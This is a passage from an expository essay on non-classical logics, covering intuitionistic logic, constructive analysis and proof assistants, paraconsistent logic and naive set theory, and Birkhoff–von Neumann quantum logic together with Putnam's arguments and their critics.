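Heyting's axioms hold at every stage of every Kripke model, and modus ponens preserves this, so every theorem does too. P ∨ ¬P fails on Monday, so it is not a theorem. The two-day model therefore shows that the law of excluded middle is independent of Heyting's axioms, just as the disc model shows that the parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms. Kripke also proved the converse: a formula that holds at every stage of every model is a theorem of intuitionistic logic. P does not have a third truth value between true and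 false on Monday. Two Belgian critics, Barzin and Errera, had claimed that Brouwer's logic has such a value, but in 1928 the Russian logician Valerii Glivenko refuted them by deriving from axioms like Heyting's that no statement can have it.

### Recovering classical arithmetic

A year later Glivenko proved that a formula A of propositional logic is a classical theorem exactly when ¬¬A is an intuitionistic one. Brouwer's argument for ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A) is a special case. The theorem does not extend to formulas with ∀x ("for every x"). One can prove ¬¬(P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)) intuitionistically for each x, but not ¬¬∀x(P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)).

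A slightly more elaborate translation handles these formulas too. Kurt Gödel published it in 1933, and Gerhard Gentzen found it independently. In arithmetic, the translation leaves equations as they are, and it keeps "and", "if … then", "not" and "for all", translating only the parts they connect. The other two expressions change. If A′ and B′ are the translations of A and B, then

A ∨ B becomes ¬(¬A′ ∧ ¬B′)

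∃x A(x) becomes ¬∀x ¬A′(x)

where ∃x means "there is an x". So "or" turns into "not neither", and "there is" turns into "not all fail to be".

Take a computable function f and the classical theorem that the equation f(x) = 0 either has a solution or has none:

∃x (f(x) = 0) ∨ ¬∃x (f(x) = 0)

The first half becomes ¬∀x ¬(f(x) = 0). Call this N. The second half becomes ¬N, so the whole formula becomes

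¬(¬N ∧ ¬¬N)

This means only that ¬N and its negation are not both true, which follows from axiom 11 for any N. The classical theorem guarantees an answer about the equation, but its translation only rules out a contradiction.

Classical and intuitionistic arithmetic have the same axioms about numbers and differ only in their logic. The translation turns each of these axioms into itself or another instance of mathematical induction, and it turns every classical proof into an intuitionistic one. Since 0 = 1 is its own translation, a contradiction in classical arithmetic would produce one in intuitionistic arithmetic. A contradiction in intuitionistic arithmetic would also be one in classical arithmetic, which only adds the law of excluded middle. If either theory is consistent, then, so is the other, and an intuitionist who accepts intuitionistic arithmetic cannot reject classical arithmetic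 on the ground that it might be inconsistent.

Gödel concluded that the intuitionistic theory is the richer one. It can express the classical theorems and also distinguish "there is an x" from "it is absurd that there is none". For many practically important theorems, the distinction makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* explains that classical and intuitionistic arithmetic prove the same statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", provided that a simple computation can check the part after "such that".

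Dropping the law of excluded middle from arithmetic adds no new theorems, but it makes the remaining ones more informative. If intuitionistic arithmetic proves "A or B", where A and B have no free variables, then it proves A or it proves B. If it proves that some number has a property, it also proves that a particular number has it, and one can extract that number from the proof. Classical arithmetic has neither feature, since it proves "A or not A" even when it can neither prove nor refute A.

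### Brouwer's analysis and Bishop's

In his theory of the real numbers, Brouwer went further than deleting an axiom. He allowed a person to produce a real number by choosing better and better rational approximations, without any rule fixed in advance. At any moment the person has made only finitely many choices. A function on the real numbers has to work with such inputs, so it must determine its value to any desired accuracy from finitely many approximations. It follows that every function defined on the whole real line is continuous.

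Brouwer's continuity theorem contradicts classical analysis. Classically, the rule that assigns 0 to negative numbers and 1 to all others defines a function with a jump at zero. For Brouwer, it does not define a function on all real numbers, because a number whose approximations so far are 0, 0, 0, … may still turn out to be slightly negative. In 1928 he used the theorem to refute the claim that every real number is either rational or not. This does not conflict with his earlier proof that no single instance of the law is refutable, because he refuted only the claim that one method decides the question for all real numbers.

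Brouwer therefore replaced the law, while the American analyst Errett Bishop, in his *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967), only deleted it. Brouwer's theory needed its own consistency proof, which logicians have since supplied relative to a theory that both sides accept. Bishop's needed none, because his theorems are also theorems of classical analysis. They also hold in Brouwer's analysis and in that of the Russian school, where every function is a computer program. Frege's question about changed meanings arises only for Brouwer's replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on constructive mathematics advises against saying that Brouwer's theory contradicts the classical one, because "function" and "real number" mean different things in the two. That seems fair, though it also makes Brouwer's results less interesting to anyone who wants to know about classical functions.

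Hilbert, the leading opponent of Brouwer's programme, objected in 1928 that taking the law away from mathematicians was like forbidding astronomers the telescope or boxers their fists. He underestimated how much mathematics would survive without it. Bishop rebuilt a large part of twentieth-century analysis without the law, including Lebesgue's theory of integration, the Hahn–Banach theorem, the spectral theorem for self-adjoint operators, and the beginnings of Banach algebra theory. His book also reads like ordinary analysis, unlike Brouwer's papers.

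Without the law of excluded middle, classical theorems often split into several versions. Classically, a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between. Suppose such a function rises from −1 to a height c, stays there between x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, and then rises to 1. If c is positive, the zero lies to the left of the plateau, and if c is negative, it lies to the right. A method for locating a zero would therefore let us conclude either that c ≥ 0 or that c ≤ 0. But if we know c only through approximations, and all of them so far are close to zero, there is no general way to decide. We can prove constructively that the function comes as close to zero as we like. We can also find an exact zero if the function has no flat stretches at height zero, meaning that near every point we can find another where its value is not zero.

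In theories of agency, the completeness axiom is that A ≼ B or B ≼ A. Read constructively, it requires a method for finding out which holds. An agent whose utilities are real numbers given by approximations has no such method in general, for the same reason that nobody can always determine the sign of c. Economists and mathematicians have worked on constructive theories of preference, utility and demand since 1982.

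Brouwer largely failed in his aim to reform mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in mathematics* notes that classical mathematics is still the most widely practised kind. Participants in the debates of the 1920s and 1930s accepted intuitionistic logic as the constructive part of classical logic, but ignored choice sequences and the theorems that depend on them. Unlike in geometry, deleting the law attracted more interest than replacing it, probably because a classical mathematician can use everything in Bishop's book without accepting any new assumptions. Brouwer did influence his opponents, though. Moschovakis and Vafeiadou (2020) find a strong effect on both Hilbert and Gödel, and according to the diary of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, a lecture by Brouwer in Vienna prompted Gödel's idea that no formal system can exhaust mathematics.

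### Proofs as programs

Intuitionistic logic has been much more successful than the intuitionists' proposed reform of mathematics, and its success has been mostly in computer science. Intuitionists treat a proof of "if A, then B" as a method for turning proofs of A into proofs of B, so one can write it as a program that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, makes this exact. Propositions correspond to types, which are the kinds of data that programs handle, and proofs of a proposition correspond to programs of its type.

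For example, a proof of A ∧ B is a pair of proofs. To prove (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A), one needs a program that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

`fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩`

This one line is a complete proof, and a computer can check it mechanically by confirming that the program has the right type. A program for A ∨ ¬A, however, would have to return either a proof or a refutation of any proposition A, without any information about A. No such program exists, so anyone who wants the law has to add it as an axiom.

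In the 1970s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed a type theory on this basis as a foundation for Bishop's kind of mathematics. In this theory a type can depend on a value, so "for every x, P(x)" corresponds to the type of functions that return a proof of P(x) for each x. Programmers have since implemented such theories in proof assistants such as Agda and Coq (now called Rocq), which help people write formal proofs and check each step. If someone proves constructively that every input has a suitable output, they can extract from the proof a program that computes the output, and the proof guarantees that the program is correct.

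People can use proof assistants without accepting Brouwer's views. The core of Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, is a type theory without the law of excluded middle. Its standard library adds three axioms. Under propositional extensionality, propositions that imply each other are equal. The quotient axiom makes related elements of a type equal in a new type, and it implies that functions are equal if they agree on every input. The axiom of choice produces an element of any type known to have one. Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle as a theorem from these three axioms.

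Radu Diaconescu showed in 1975 that the axiom of choice implies excluded middle, a result Bishop had anticipated in an exercise. Given a proposition P, let U contain 0, and also 1 if P is true. Let V contain 1, and also 0 if P is true. A choice function gives an element u of U and an element v of V. By the definition of the two sets, either P is true, or u = 0 and v = 1. In the second case P cannot be true, because then U and V would be the same set and the function would give the same element for both. So P is either true or false. Anyone who gives up excluded middle in such a theory of sets therefore has to give up the full axiom of choice as well, which explains why Bishop's followers usually reject that axiom.

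Lean's documentation distinguishes two uses of classical reasoning. If a definition uses choice to produce data, such as a number, the user must mark it as noncomputable. If the classical axioms occur only inside proofs, the program still runs because the compiler discards proofs, although Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, may be unable to evaluate it. Lean's reference manual gives as an example a function that returns a number itself if it is odd and the next number if it is even, along with a proof that the result is odd. The proof depends on all three axioms, yet the compiled function correctly returns 5 for both 4 and 5. Users can check whether they have stayed within the constructive part with a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

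Brouwer had not wanted a formal system of intuitionistic logic. He held that logic only describes patterns in mathematical language and can never lead to a truth that couldn't be reached without it. Heyting wrote in 1978 that he regretted being known mainly for his 1930 papers, because they had drawn attention away from Brouwer's ideas and towards the formal system. But others could use the system without sharing those ideas, and many of them now add the law of excluded middle back whenever they need it.

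## The rule that a contradiction entails everything, and paraconsistent logic

Intuitionists gave up the law of excluded middle but kept Heyting's tenth axiom, ¬A → (A → B), under which a contradiction implies any statement B, for instance that Paris is in Peru. Logicians call this principle explosion, and a logic without it is paraconsistent. Explosion follows from rules that look harmless, even though it seems arbitrary itself.

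1. A and not A. (assumption)
2. A. (from 1)
3. A or B. (from 2)
4. Not A. (from 1)
5. B. (from 3 and 4)

Step 5 uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that "A or B" and "not A" together entail B. Most paraconsistent logicians reject this step. If A is both true and false, then "A or B" is true because of A alone, and the falsity of A is no reason to believe B.

Explosion is much newer than the parallel postulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed it. William of Soissons discovered the argument above in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School answered it in the late fifteenth by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only when Boole, Frege and Russell gave logic its mathematical form.

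A theory is trivial if it contains every statement in its language. In classical logic every inconsistent theory is trivial, because a contradiction entails everything. Without that rule, a theory can be inconsistent but not trivial, so logicians ask for a proof of non-triviality instead of a proof of consistency.

### Why anyone would want this

Some useful theories and databases are inconsistent. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which Bohr also used, imply that it must radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction. A database becomes inconsistent when two clerks enter different birth dates for one patient. A program that reasoned classically from both entries could derive any answer to any query. Cleaning the data first does not fully solve this problem, because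 no general algorithm detects every inconsistency.

The same goes for people. David Hume confessed in 1740 that he could neither correct his former opinions nor make them consistent. The logicians Schotch and Jennings, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, remark that it would not help to tell Hume that every sentence would be true if all his opinions were true.

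The other motives are paradoxes. One is the liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Another comes from naive set theory, which has two axioms. Comprehension provides, for every condition, a set whose members are exactly the things that meet the condition. Extensionality makes sets with the same members identical. Comprehension allows sets that contain themselves, which is not contradictory. It also provides a set r of all sets that do not contain themselves, and Bertrand Russell noticed that r contains itself if and only if it does not.

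Set theorists usually respond by weakening comprehension, but a paraconsistent logician can keep it and weaken the logic instead. Like any deletion, dropping explosion yields no new theorems by itself, but it allows an axiom that classical logic cannot accommodate. Some who do this are dialetheists, who hold that certain contradictions are true, while others only want to reason sensibly from inconsistent data.

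### From Jaśkowski to the Logic of Paradox

In 1948, Stanisław Jaśkowski published the first formal paraconsistent system to attract a following. He imagined a discussion among people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. A statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it, so "A" and "not A" can both hold. Their conjunction doesn't hold, because no participant asserts both. The argument for explosion fails because the system doesn't allow combining one participant's "A or B" with another's "not A".

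Newton da Costa developed a family of paraconsistent systems in Brazil from 1963 on. In their modern form, the formula ∘A means that A behaves consistently. A and not A do not imply an arbitrary B, but A, not A and ∘A together do. Assuming ∘A therefore allows disjunctive syllogism to be used on A as in classical logic. Da Costa wrote in 1974 that inconsistent systems would be as interesting to study as non-Euclidean geometries, because they would clarify how logical principles depend on one another.

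In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed four truth values for computers to use. A computer may have been told that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or neither. If one source reports that a flight has landed and another denies it, the statement that it has landed gets the value "both". A statement about the flight's catering, which neither source mentioned, gets "neither". The values record only what the computer has been told, so using "both" doesn't require anyone to believe that the flight has landed and not landed.

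Leaving out the value "neither" gives the Logic of Paradox, or LP, which Graham Priest introduced in *The logic of paradox* (1979). Its values, from highest to lowest, are t (true only), b (both true and false) and f (false only). Negation swaps t and f and leaves b alone. "A and B" takes the lower of the values of A and B, and "A or B" takes the higher. The material conditional A ⊃ B is short for "not A or B".

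| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

A statement with the value b is true as well as false, so an argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is t or b whenever all its premises are t or b. In the sixth row, A is b and B is f. Explosion fails there because ¬A and the conjunction of A and ¬A are also b. Disjunctive syllogism fails in the same row, since its premises, A ∨ B and ¬A, are b and its conclusion, B, is f.

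Modus ponens for the material conditional also fails, because A and A ⊃ B can both have the value b while B has the value f. This is the same failure, since A ⊃ B means "not A or B", and inferring B from that and A is disjunctive syllogism with the negation moved into the disjunction.

LP nevertheless has exactly the same theorems as classical logic. If a formula gets the value f under some assignment, it keeps that value when we change each b in the assignment to either t or f, so it is not a classical theorem. Unlike intuitionists, who reject some classical theorems, Priest rejects only rules of inference. Even ¬(A ∧ ¬A) is a theorem of LP, so anyone who accepts a contradiction in this logic also has to accept its negation.

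### Getting disjunctive syllogism back

Mathematicians use disjunctive syllogism constantly, and Priest did not want to stop them. He observed that it fails only where there are contradictions, and in 1991 he proposed to assume no more of these than the premises require. In his minimally inconsistent version of LP, an argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every model of the premises that has as few b's as possible. (One model has fewer than another if its statements with the value b are some but not all of the other's.)

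The premises p and "not p or q" have only one minimal model, which has no b's and makes p and q both t, so q follows. Adding the premise "not p" forces every model to give p the value b, and q can then be f, so q no longer follows. With consistent premises, the logic agrees with classical logic. Unlike in classical logic, however, a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion.

Beall (2011), in *Multiple-Conclusion LP and Default Classicality*, avoids this loss by allowing arguments with several conclusions, at least one of which must hold. In LP, "A or B" and "not A" together entail that either B or the contradiction "A and not A" holds. Someone who thinks A is consistent can then rule out the contradiction and infer B, but that step relies on what they know about A, not on logic.

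### Curry's paradox

In 1942 Haskell Curry found a paradox that contains no negation. In its set-theoretic version, comprehension implies that for any statement π there is a set c of all x such that if x ∈ x, then π. If K is the statement "c ∈ c", then K is equivalent to K → π by the definition of c.

1. Suppose K.
2. Then K → π, by the equivalence.
3. So π, by modus ponens from 1 and 2.
4. Since π followed from supposing K, we have K → π without the supposition.
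5. So K, by the equivalence.
6. So π, by modus ponens from 4 and 5.

Every statement is therefore a theorem, and the proof did not use explosion. A weaker negation does not prevent this if the conditional still permits these six steps. In the relevant logic R, for example, explosion fails, but naive set theory is still trivial. Intuitionistic logic does not prevent it either, since all six steps are valid there.

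The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sorts the possible escapes. The commonest is to reject contraction, the rule that takes us from K → (K → π) to K → π. Steps 1 to 4 rely on it, because they use the supposition K twice, once to get the conditional and once to apply it. Some logicians accordingly keep count of how often an argument uses an assumption, and stop at step 3. Others accept step 3 but deny that it justifies the conditional in step 4. A more recent proposal is to give up modus ponens itself, which blocks step 6. One can also keep classical logic and restrict comprehension, as most set theorists do. (Martin Löb published a version about truth in 1955, after a referee noticed that the method of his theorem about provability led to it.)

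LP escapes Curry's paradox because its conditional does not obey modus ponens. Restall (1992), in *A note on naive set theory in LP*, proved that naive set theory is non-trivial in this logic and described some of its problems. Both points can be illustrated with a model that has only one object, a, where "a ∈ a" is both true and false. A material biconditional is never simply false when one side is both true and false, so comprehension holds for every condition. Extensionality holds because there is only one object. But "there are two different objects" is simply false in the model, so the theory is non-trivial but too weak to prove that two different objects exist.

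*Expressive Limitations of Naïve Set Theory in LP and Minimally Inconsistent LP* (Thomas, 2014) shows that naïve set theory in the paraconsistent logic LP cannot prove that there are sets that behave like ordered pairs, or even like sets with a single member. Hardly any mathematics is possible without these.

Minimising contradictions makes matters worse here. Priest had proved that his stronger, minimally inconsistent logic never makes a theory trivial if the theory was non-trivial in LP. But Thomas found that in two of four versions of that logic, the only minimal model of naive set theory has one element. In those two versions the theory is not quite trivial, but it is useless to a mathematician because it implies that exactly one thing exists and that every statement about membership alone is both true and false.

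### How much mathematics survives

The more promising approach adds a second conditional to the logic, one that obeys modus ponens but not contraction. It comes from the weaker relevant logics, in which A → B is a logical truth only if A and B share some subject matter. Ross Brady proved in 1989 that naive set theory with such a conditional is non-trivial, and extended the result in a 2006 book. Russell's contradiction is a theorem of this theory, but it does not entail every statement.

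Zach Weber has since studied what can be proved there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* reports that he derived the axiom of choice and Cantor's theorem, which says that every set has more subsets than members. He also refuted the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory leave undecided. The refutation settles less than it would in a consistent theory, because it does not rule out a proof, and some of the statements he considered are both provable and refutable.

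Weber's *Paradoxes and Inconsistent Mathematics* (2021) goes on to arithmetic, algebra, real analysis and topology. In his review, Jc Beall ranks the book among the most important in the field since the pioneering works, but strongly disagrees with its programme. Others in the field are less ambitious. *Paraconsistency in Mathematics* (Weber 2022) distinguishes, roughly, between moderate approaches, which aim to add inconsistent structures to the classical ones, and radical approaches, which aim to replace the classical ones.

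In the 1970s Robert Meyer combined the usual axioms of arithmetic with a relevant logic and used a model with only two numbers, odd and even. In this model 0 = 2 is true, because both are even, and also false, because 0 and 2 are ordinarily different numbers. But 0 = 1 is only false. Since all the axioms hold in the model, 0 = 1 cannot be derived from them. The proof needs only elementary finite reasoning, because the model has just two elements to check.

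David Hilbert wanted a proof of this kind for all of mathematics, but Gödel's second theorem rules one out for the consistency of classical arithmetic. Meyer proved only that a contradiction in his system could not affect any calculation, not that the system is consistent. He hoped to show that it contains all of classical arithmetic, which would have made the result far more valuable, but it turned out not to.

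In analysis, Maarten McKubre-Jordens and Weber have reworked Archimedes' method for finding areas. They prove statements of the form "either the classical result or a contradiction", much like the two conclusions in Beall's logic. A reader who rules out the contradiction recovers the classical theorem.

### Has the subject changed?

In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that people who call some contradictions true are no longer talking about negation. He held that the rules for "not" are part of its meaning, so a logician who tries to deny a law of logic only changes the subject. Frege had made the same objection about points and lines in geometry.

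Priest can answer that LP doesn't change the meaning of "not". "Not A" is true exactly if A is false, and false exactly if A is true, which a classical logician also accepts. They disagree about whether a statement can be both true and false, which looks like a disagreement about statements rather than about "not". I think this reply is good but incomplete, because a classical logician can define a stronger "not", which is true exactly if A is not true at all, and otherwise only false. Explosion holds for this word, and a liar sentence built with it makes the theory trivial. Priest has to deny that the definition gives the word a meaning, which is much harder to believe than that some database contains a contradiction.

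Timothy Williamson gives a different argument in *Semantic Paradoxes and Abductive Methodology* (2017). He thinks we should choose a logic as scientists choose a theory, by its simplicity, strength and fit with what we already know. Classical logic is simple and strong, and the mathematics that scientists use depends on it. Weakening it to save a principle about truth hampers reasoning in every subject, whereas restricting the principle affects only talk about truth.

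One reply is that strength is a virtue only in an otherwise acceptable theory, and that we should compare whole packages. The choice is then between classical logic with restricted comprehension and a weaker logic with full comprehension, and the second package has the simpler set theory. Priest can add that classical reasoning remains available wherever there is no contradiction. In set theory, though, the results so far favour Williamson. Naive set theory in LP has the simple axioms but cannot yield ordered pairs, and the systems that do better need a complicated conditional. In *Metatheory and dialetheism*, Priest (2020) grants that issues remain in treating truth, validity and sets this way.

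### Agents with inconsistent beliefs

None of this counts against using a paraconsistent logic for a database, because the user wants sensible answers despite errors in the data, and whether "not" has kept its meaning hardly matters for that purpose. Computer scientists have developed Belnap's idea in several ways, including annotated logics, which researchers have used in robotics and in expert systems for medical diagnosis.

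Belief revision, the study of how an agent should change its beliefs given new information, is closer to the theory of agency. In the standard theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, an agent believes everything that follows classically from its beliefs. An agent with inconsistent beliefs therefore believes everything. If two agents each make a small mistake that leaves their beliefs inconsistent, one about a train time and the other about a chemical formula, they end up with the same beliefs. In 2016, Patrick Girard and Koji Tanaka proposed an account that uses a paraconsistent logic, so that such agents can keep different beliefs and still have something to revise.

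Some inconsistencies may even be reasonable. In the paradox of the preface, the author of a careful book believes each of its claims but also believes, from experience with books, that at least one of them is wrong. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. Jaśkowski's logic suits this author because it allows all these beliefs without their conjunction. LP does not, because in LP the author must also believe that every claim is true. However, probabilities can describe the author's position without any contradiction, as 99% for each claim and 5% for all of them together. The paradox is therefore weaker evidence for paraconsistent logic than the patient with two birth dates.

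## The distributive law and quantum logic

In Schröder's lattices the distributive law can fail while the other laws of the algebra of classes hold. In logic, the law says that "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". For example, if a guest is late and is coming by car or by train, then the guest is either late and coming by car or late and coming by train. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann found that the law fails for a natural class of statements about quantum systems. About thirty years later the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that physics had refuted the law altogether, and that quantum logic should replace classical logic. Quantum logic did not replace it, and Putnam eventually gave up the idea.

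### Propositions as subspaces

*The Logic of Quantum Mechanics* (Birkhoff and von Neumann, 1936) begins with classical mechanics, where the state of a system is a point in a space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all its particles. A proposition about the system corresponds to the set of points at which it is true. "And" corresponds to intersection, "or" to union and "not" to complement, so the distributive law holds for propositions because it holds for sets.

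In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a vector of length 1 in a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with lengths and angles and often infinitely many dimensions. A proposition that an experiment can test corresponds to a closed subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin (in finitely many dimensions, every subspace is closed). The probability that the system passes the test is the squared length of the state's projection onto the subspace, so the system is certain to pass if the state lies in the subspace and certain to fail if the state is perpendicular to it.

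The intersection of two subspaces is a subspace, so "and" can still mean intersection. But the union of two distinct lines is not a subspace, so Birkhoff and von Neumann took "p or q" to be the smallest closed subspace that contains both p and q. They took "not p" to be the subspace of all vectors perpendicular to p. One proposition implies another if its subspace lies inside the other's.

### Three lines in a plane

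A plane is enough to represent the polarisation of a photon. Let q be the horizontal axis, r the vertical axis and p the diagonal at 45° between them. A photon whose state lies on one of these lines is certain to pass a polarising filter set at the same angle. A photon on the diagonal has only a one-half probability of passing a horizontal filter.

The smallest subspace containing both axes is the whole plane, so "q or r" is true of every photon, and "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to p. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, which is not a possible state. So "p and q" and "p and r" are both impossible, and no photon satisfies "(p and q) or (p and r)", although a photon polarised at 45° satisfies "p and (q or r)". Birkhoff and von Neumann's own example has the same structure. In it, q and r are the propositions that a particle is on one side or the other of a plane, and p is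 the proposition that its state is symmetric about that plane.

Since r is perpendicular to q, it is "not q", so "q or r" is an instance of the law of excluded middle. It holds even for the diagonal photon, for which neither q nor "not q" is true. Intuitionists give up excluded middle and keep the distributive law, while quantum logic does the reverse. Birkhoff and von Neumann noticed this contrast and suggested that the distributive law was "the weakest link in the algebra of logic".

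Birkhoff and von Neumann replaced the distributive law with a weaker one, the modular law, under which "a or (b and c)" equals "(a or b) and c" whenever a implies c. This follows from the distributive law, which turns the first formula into "(a or b) and (a or c)", where "a or c" is just c. The modular law holds for the subspaces of any finite-dimensional space, but they gave a counterexample in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the usual setting of quantum mechanics. They chose to keep the law and use an abstract projective geometry as their model instead of Hilbert space. Rédei (2007), in *The birth of quantum logic*, uses von Neumann's letters to reconstruct why.

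Later researchers kept Hilbert space and weakened the law again. Under the orthomodular law, if a implies b, then b equals "a or (b and not a)". Closed subspaces always obey this law. Lattices that have a suitable negation and obey it are called orthomodular lattices.

### Putnam's argument from geometry

Putnam took up quantum logic from the physicist David Finkelstein, and in 1968 published *Is Logic Empirical?* His answer was that "logic is as empirical as geometry" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*).

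Putnam (1974), in *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, illustrates the analogy between geometry and logic with a traveller who goes straight ahead, never turns back, and reaches the same place twice. For thousands of years people would have called that a contradiction, but since general relativity it is conceivable. One can still save Euclidean geometry by insisting that the line was not straight or the place not the same, but then one has to accept mysterious forces and other causal anomalies. Putnam thought that keeping classical logic in quantum mechanics similarly requires strange forces or an unexplained boundary between the observer and the observed system.

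Putnam's main example in 1968 was the two-slit experiment, in which electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and leave spots on a screen. Suppose that with only slit A open, 1% of the electrons that get through land in a small region R, and that the same is true of slit B. If every electron goes through A or B, it seems that 1% should land in R with both slits open. But the screen then shows light and dark bands, and if R lies in a dark band, almost no electrons land there. Putnam blamed the wrong prediction on the distributive law, which the calculation needs in order to split "the electron lands in R, and it went through A or B" into two cases.

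He also hoped to explain measurement. In his view, a particle always has a position and a momentum, and measuring either one only reveals what was already there. Yet for any particular position and any particular momentum, it is a contradiction that the particle has both. In classical logic these claims are inconsistent, because a form of the distributive law lets us infer from "it has some position" and "it has some momentum" that it has some particular pair of them.

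Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, finds three claims in Putnam's work. The first is that quantum mechanics gives us reason to use a non-classical logic for some propositions, the second is that this logic is the true one everywhere, and the third is that adopting it removes the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. The dispute is about the second and third. Bacciagaluppi finds the first fairly uncontroversial, since one can similarly use intuitionistic logic to talk about constructions without giving up classical logic elsewhere.

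### The slits and the cat

The two-slit argument goes wrong before it uses the distributive law. Maudlin (2018) points out in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory* that the first two experiments measure what happens when only one slit is open. No logic, classical or otherwise, lets us derive from this what happens when both are open. Putnam needed a further assumption about physics, that opening the second slit makes no difference to an electron passing through the first. He also did not derive the light and dark bands from quantum logic, whereas general relativity did explain an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury.

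The measurement problem also remains. In von Neumann's formulation of quantum mechanics, a state changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation until somebody makes a measurement, and then it jumps. But a measuring device is made of particles, so the equation should apply to it too. If a cat's survival depends on whether a photon passes a filter, then under the equation the cat can end up in a superposition, a sum of a live state and a dead one.

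In quantum logic, "the cat is alive or the cat is dead" is true of this state. But "horizontal or vertical" is also true of the diagonal photon, which is neither. The truth of the first sentence therefore does not explain why anyone who looks will find the cat alive or dead. Bacciagaluppi argues that Putnam read the quantum "or" as if one of its parts had to be true, as the classical "or" requires.

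Polarising filters are also evidence against the idea that measurements only reveal what was there. No light gets through a horizontal filter followed by a vertical one. Adding a third filter at 45° between them lets an eighth of the original beam through, so the middle filter must have changed the photons.

### The missing conditional

If we read "if p, then q" as "not p or q", modus ponens fails in the photon example, as it does in LP. Here "not p" is the other diagonal, which together with the horizontal axis spans the plane, so "not p or q" is true of every photon. A photon polarised at 45° therefore satisfies both p and "not p or q", but not q. Birkhoff and von Neumann noted in a footnote that, given their other axioms, the distributive law is equivalent to the rule that p implies q whenever "not p or q" is certain.

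No other definition solves the problem completely. Besides modus ponens, people ordinarily rely on argument by cases and conditional proof. Conditional proof is the rule that if a premise together with p entails a conclusion, then the premise alone entails "if p, then the conclusion". Applied to the three lines, these rules produce unacceptable conclusions.

1. q and p together entail an impossibility, since the two lines meet only at the origin.
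2. So q entails "if p, then an impossibility", by conditional proof.
3. r entails the same thing, for the same reason.
4. So "q or r" entails it, by cases.
5. "q or r" is true of every photon, so "if p, then an impossibility" is too.
6. So p is impossible, by modus ponens.

But photons polarised at 45° exist. The same reasoning shows that any lattice with a conditional that obeys these rules is distributive.

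The usual substitute is "not p or (p and q)", which obeys modus ponens but not conditional proof. It is true of a system exactly when the system, if it passed a test for p, would then be certain to pass one for q. It agrees with the ordinary conditional for compatible propositions, meaning those whose tests do not disturb each other. For other propositions, oddly, q can be true when "if p, then q" is not. With p as polarisation at 45° and q as horizontal polarisation, this happens for a horizontally polarised photon, because after passing a 45° filter it would no longer be certain to pass a horizontal one. Bacciagaluppi compares the substitute to a counterfactual conditional, and it makes good sense as one, but it is much less suitable for writing proofs.

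### Classical logic in the background

Putnam did not propose to change the logic of mathematics or of reasoning about large objects. In *Quantum Logic and Meaning*, Hellman asks where exactly classical logic is supposed to take over. The theory of Hilbert spaces, including the proof that the distributive law fails for subspaces, is ordinary classical mathematics. Unlike Bishop, who rebuilt analysis in the logic he recommended, Putnam left the mathematics of quantum mechanics as it was.

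In *The Question of Logic*, Kripke makes the more general objection that nobody can adopt a logic as one adopts a scientific theory, because formulating and assessing any theory already requires logical principles. This objection may be too strong, since mathematicians have learned to reason without excluded middle. *Quantum logic and logical schizophrenia*, the abstract of a talk, partially defends Putnam by arguing that even if quantum logic is the true logic, classical reasoning could be admissible in familiar cases, including the debate over which logic is true.

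That defence does not deal with Maudlin's simplest objection, that the new connectives can be used alongside the old ones. The diagonal photon's state lies in the span of the two axes but not on either axis. This accurate description uses both the classical "or" and the quantum one. Quine's complaint about changing the subject is stronger here than against Priest, because physicists use both meanings of "or".

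A defender of quantum logic can reply that the classical "or" has no physical meaning. Suppose A and B are quantities with incompatible measurements. In classical physics, "A = 4 or B = 9" holds exactly when the product (A − 4)(B − 9) is zero, but in quantum mechanics this product generally does not represent a measurable quantity. Bacciagaluppi thinks this is probably the best case for revising logic, and credits much of it to Michael Dickson. But the defender still has to explain why the classical "or" works so well for cats and instrument readings, which leads back to the measurement problem.

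### Putnam's retreat

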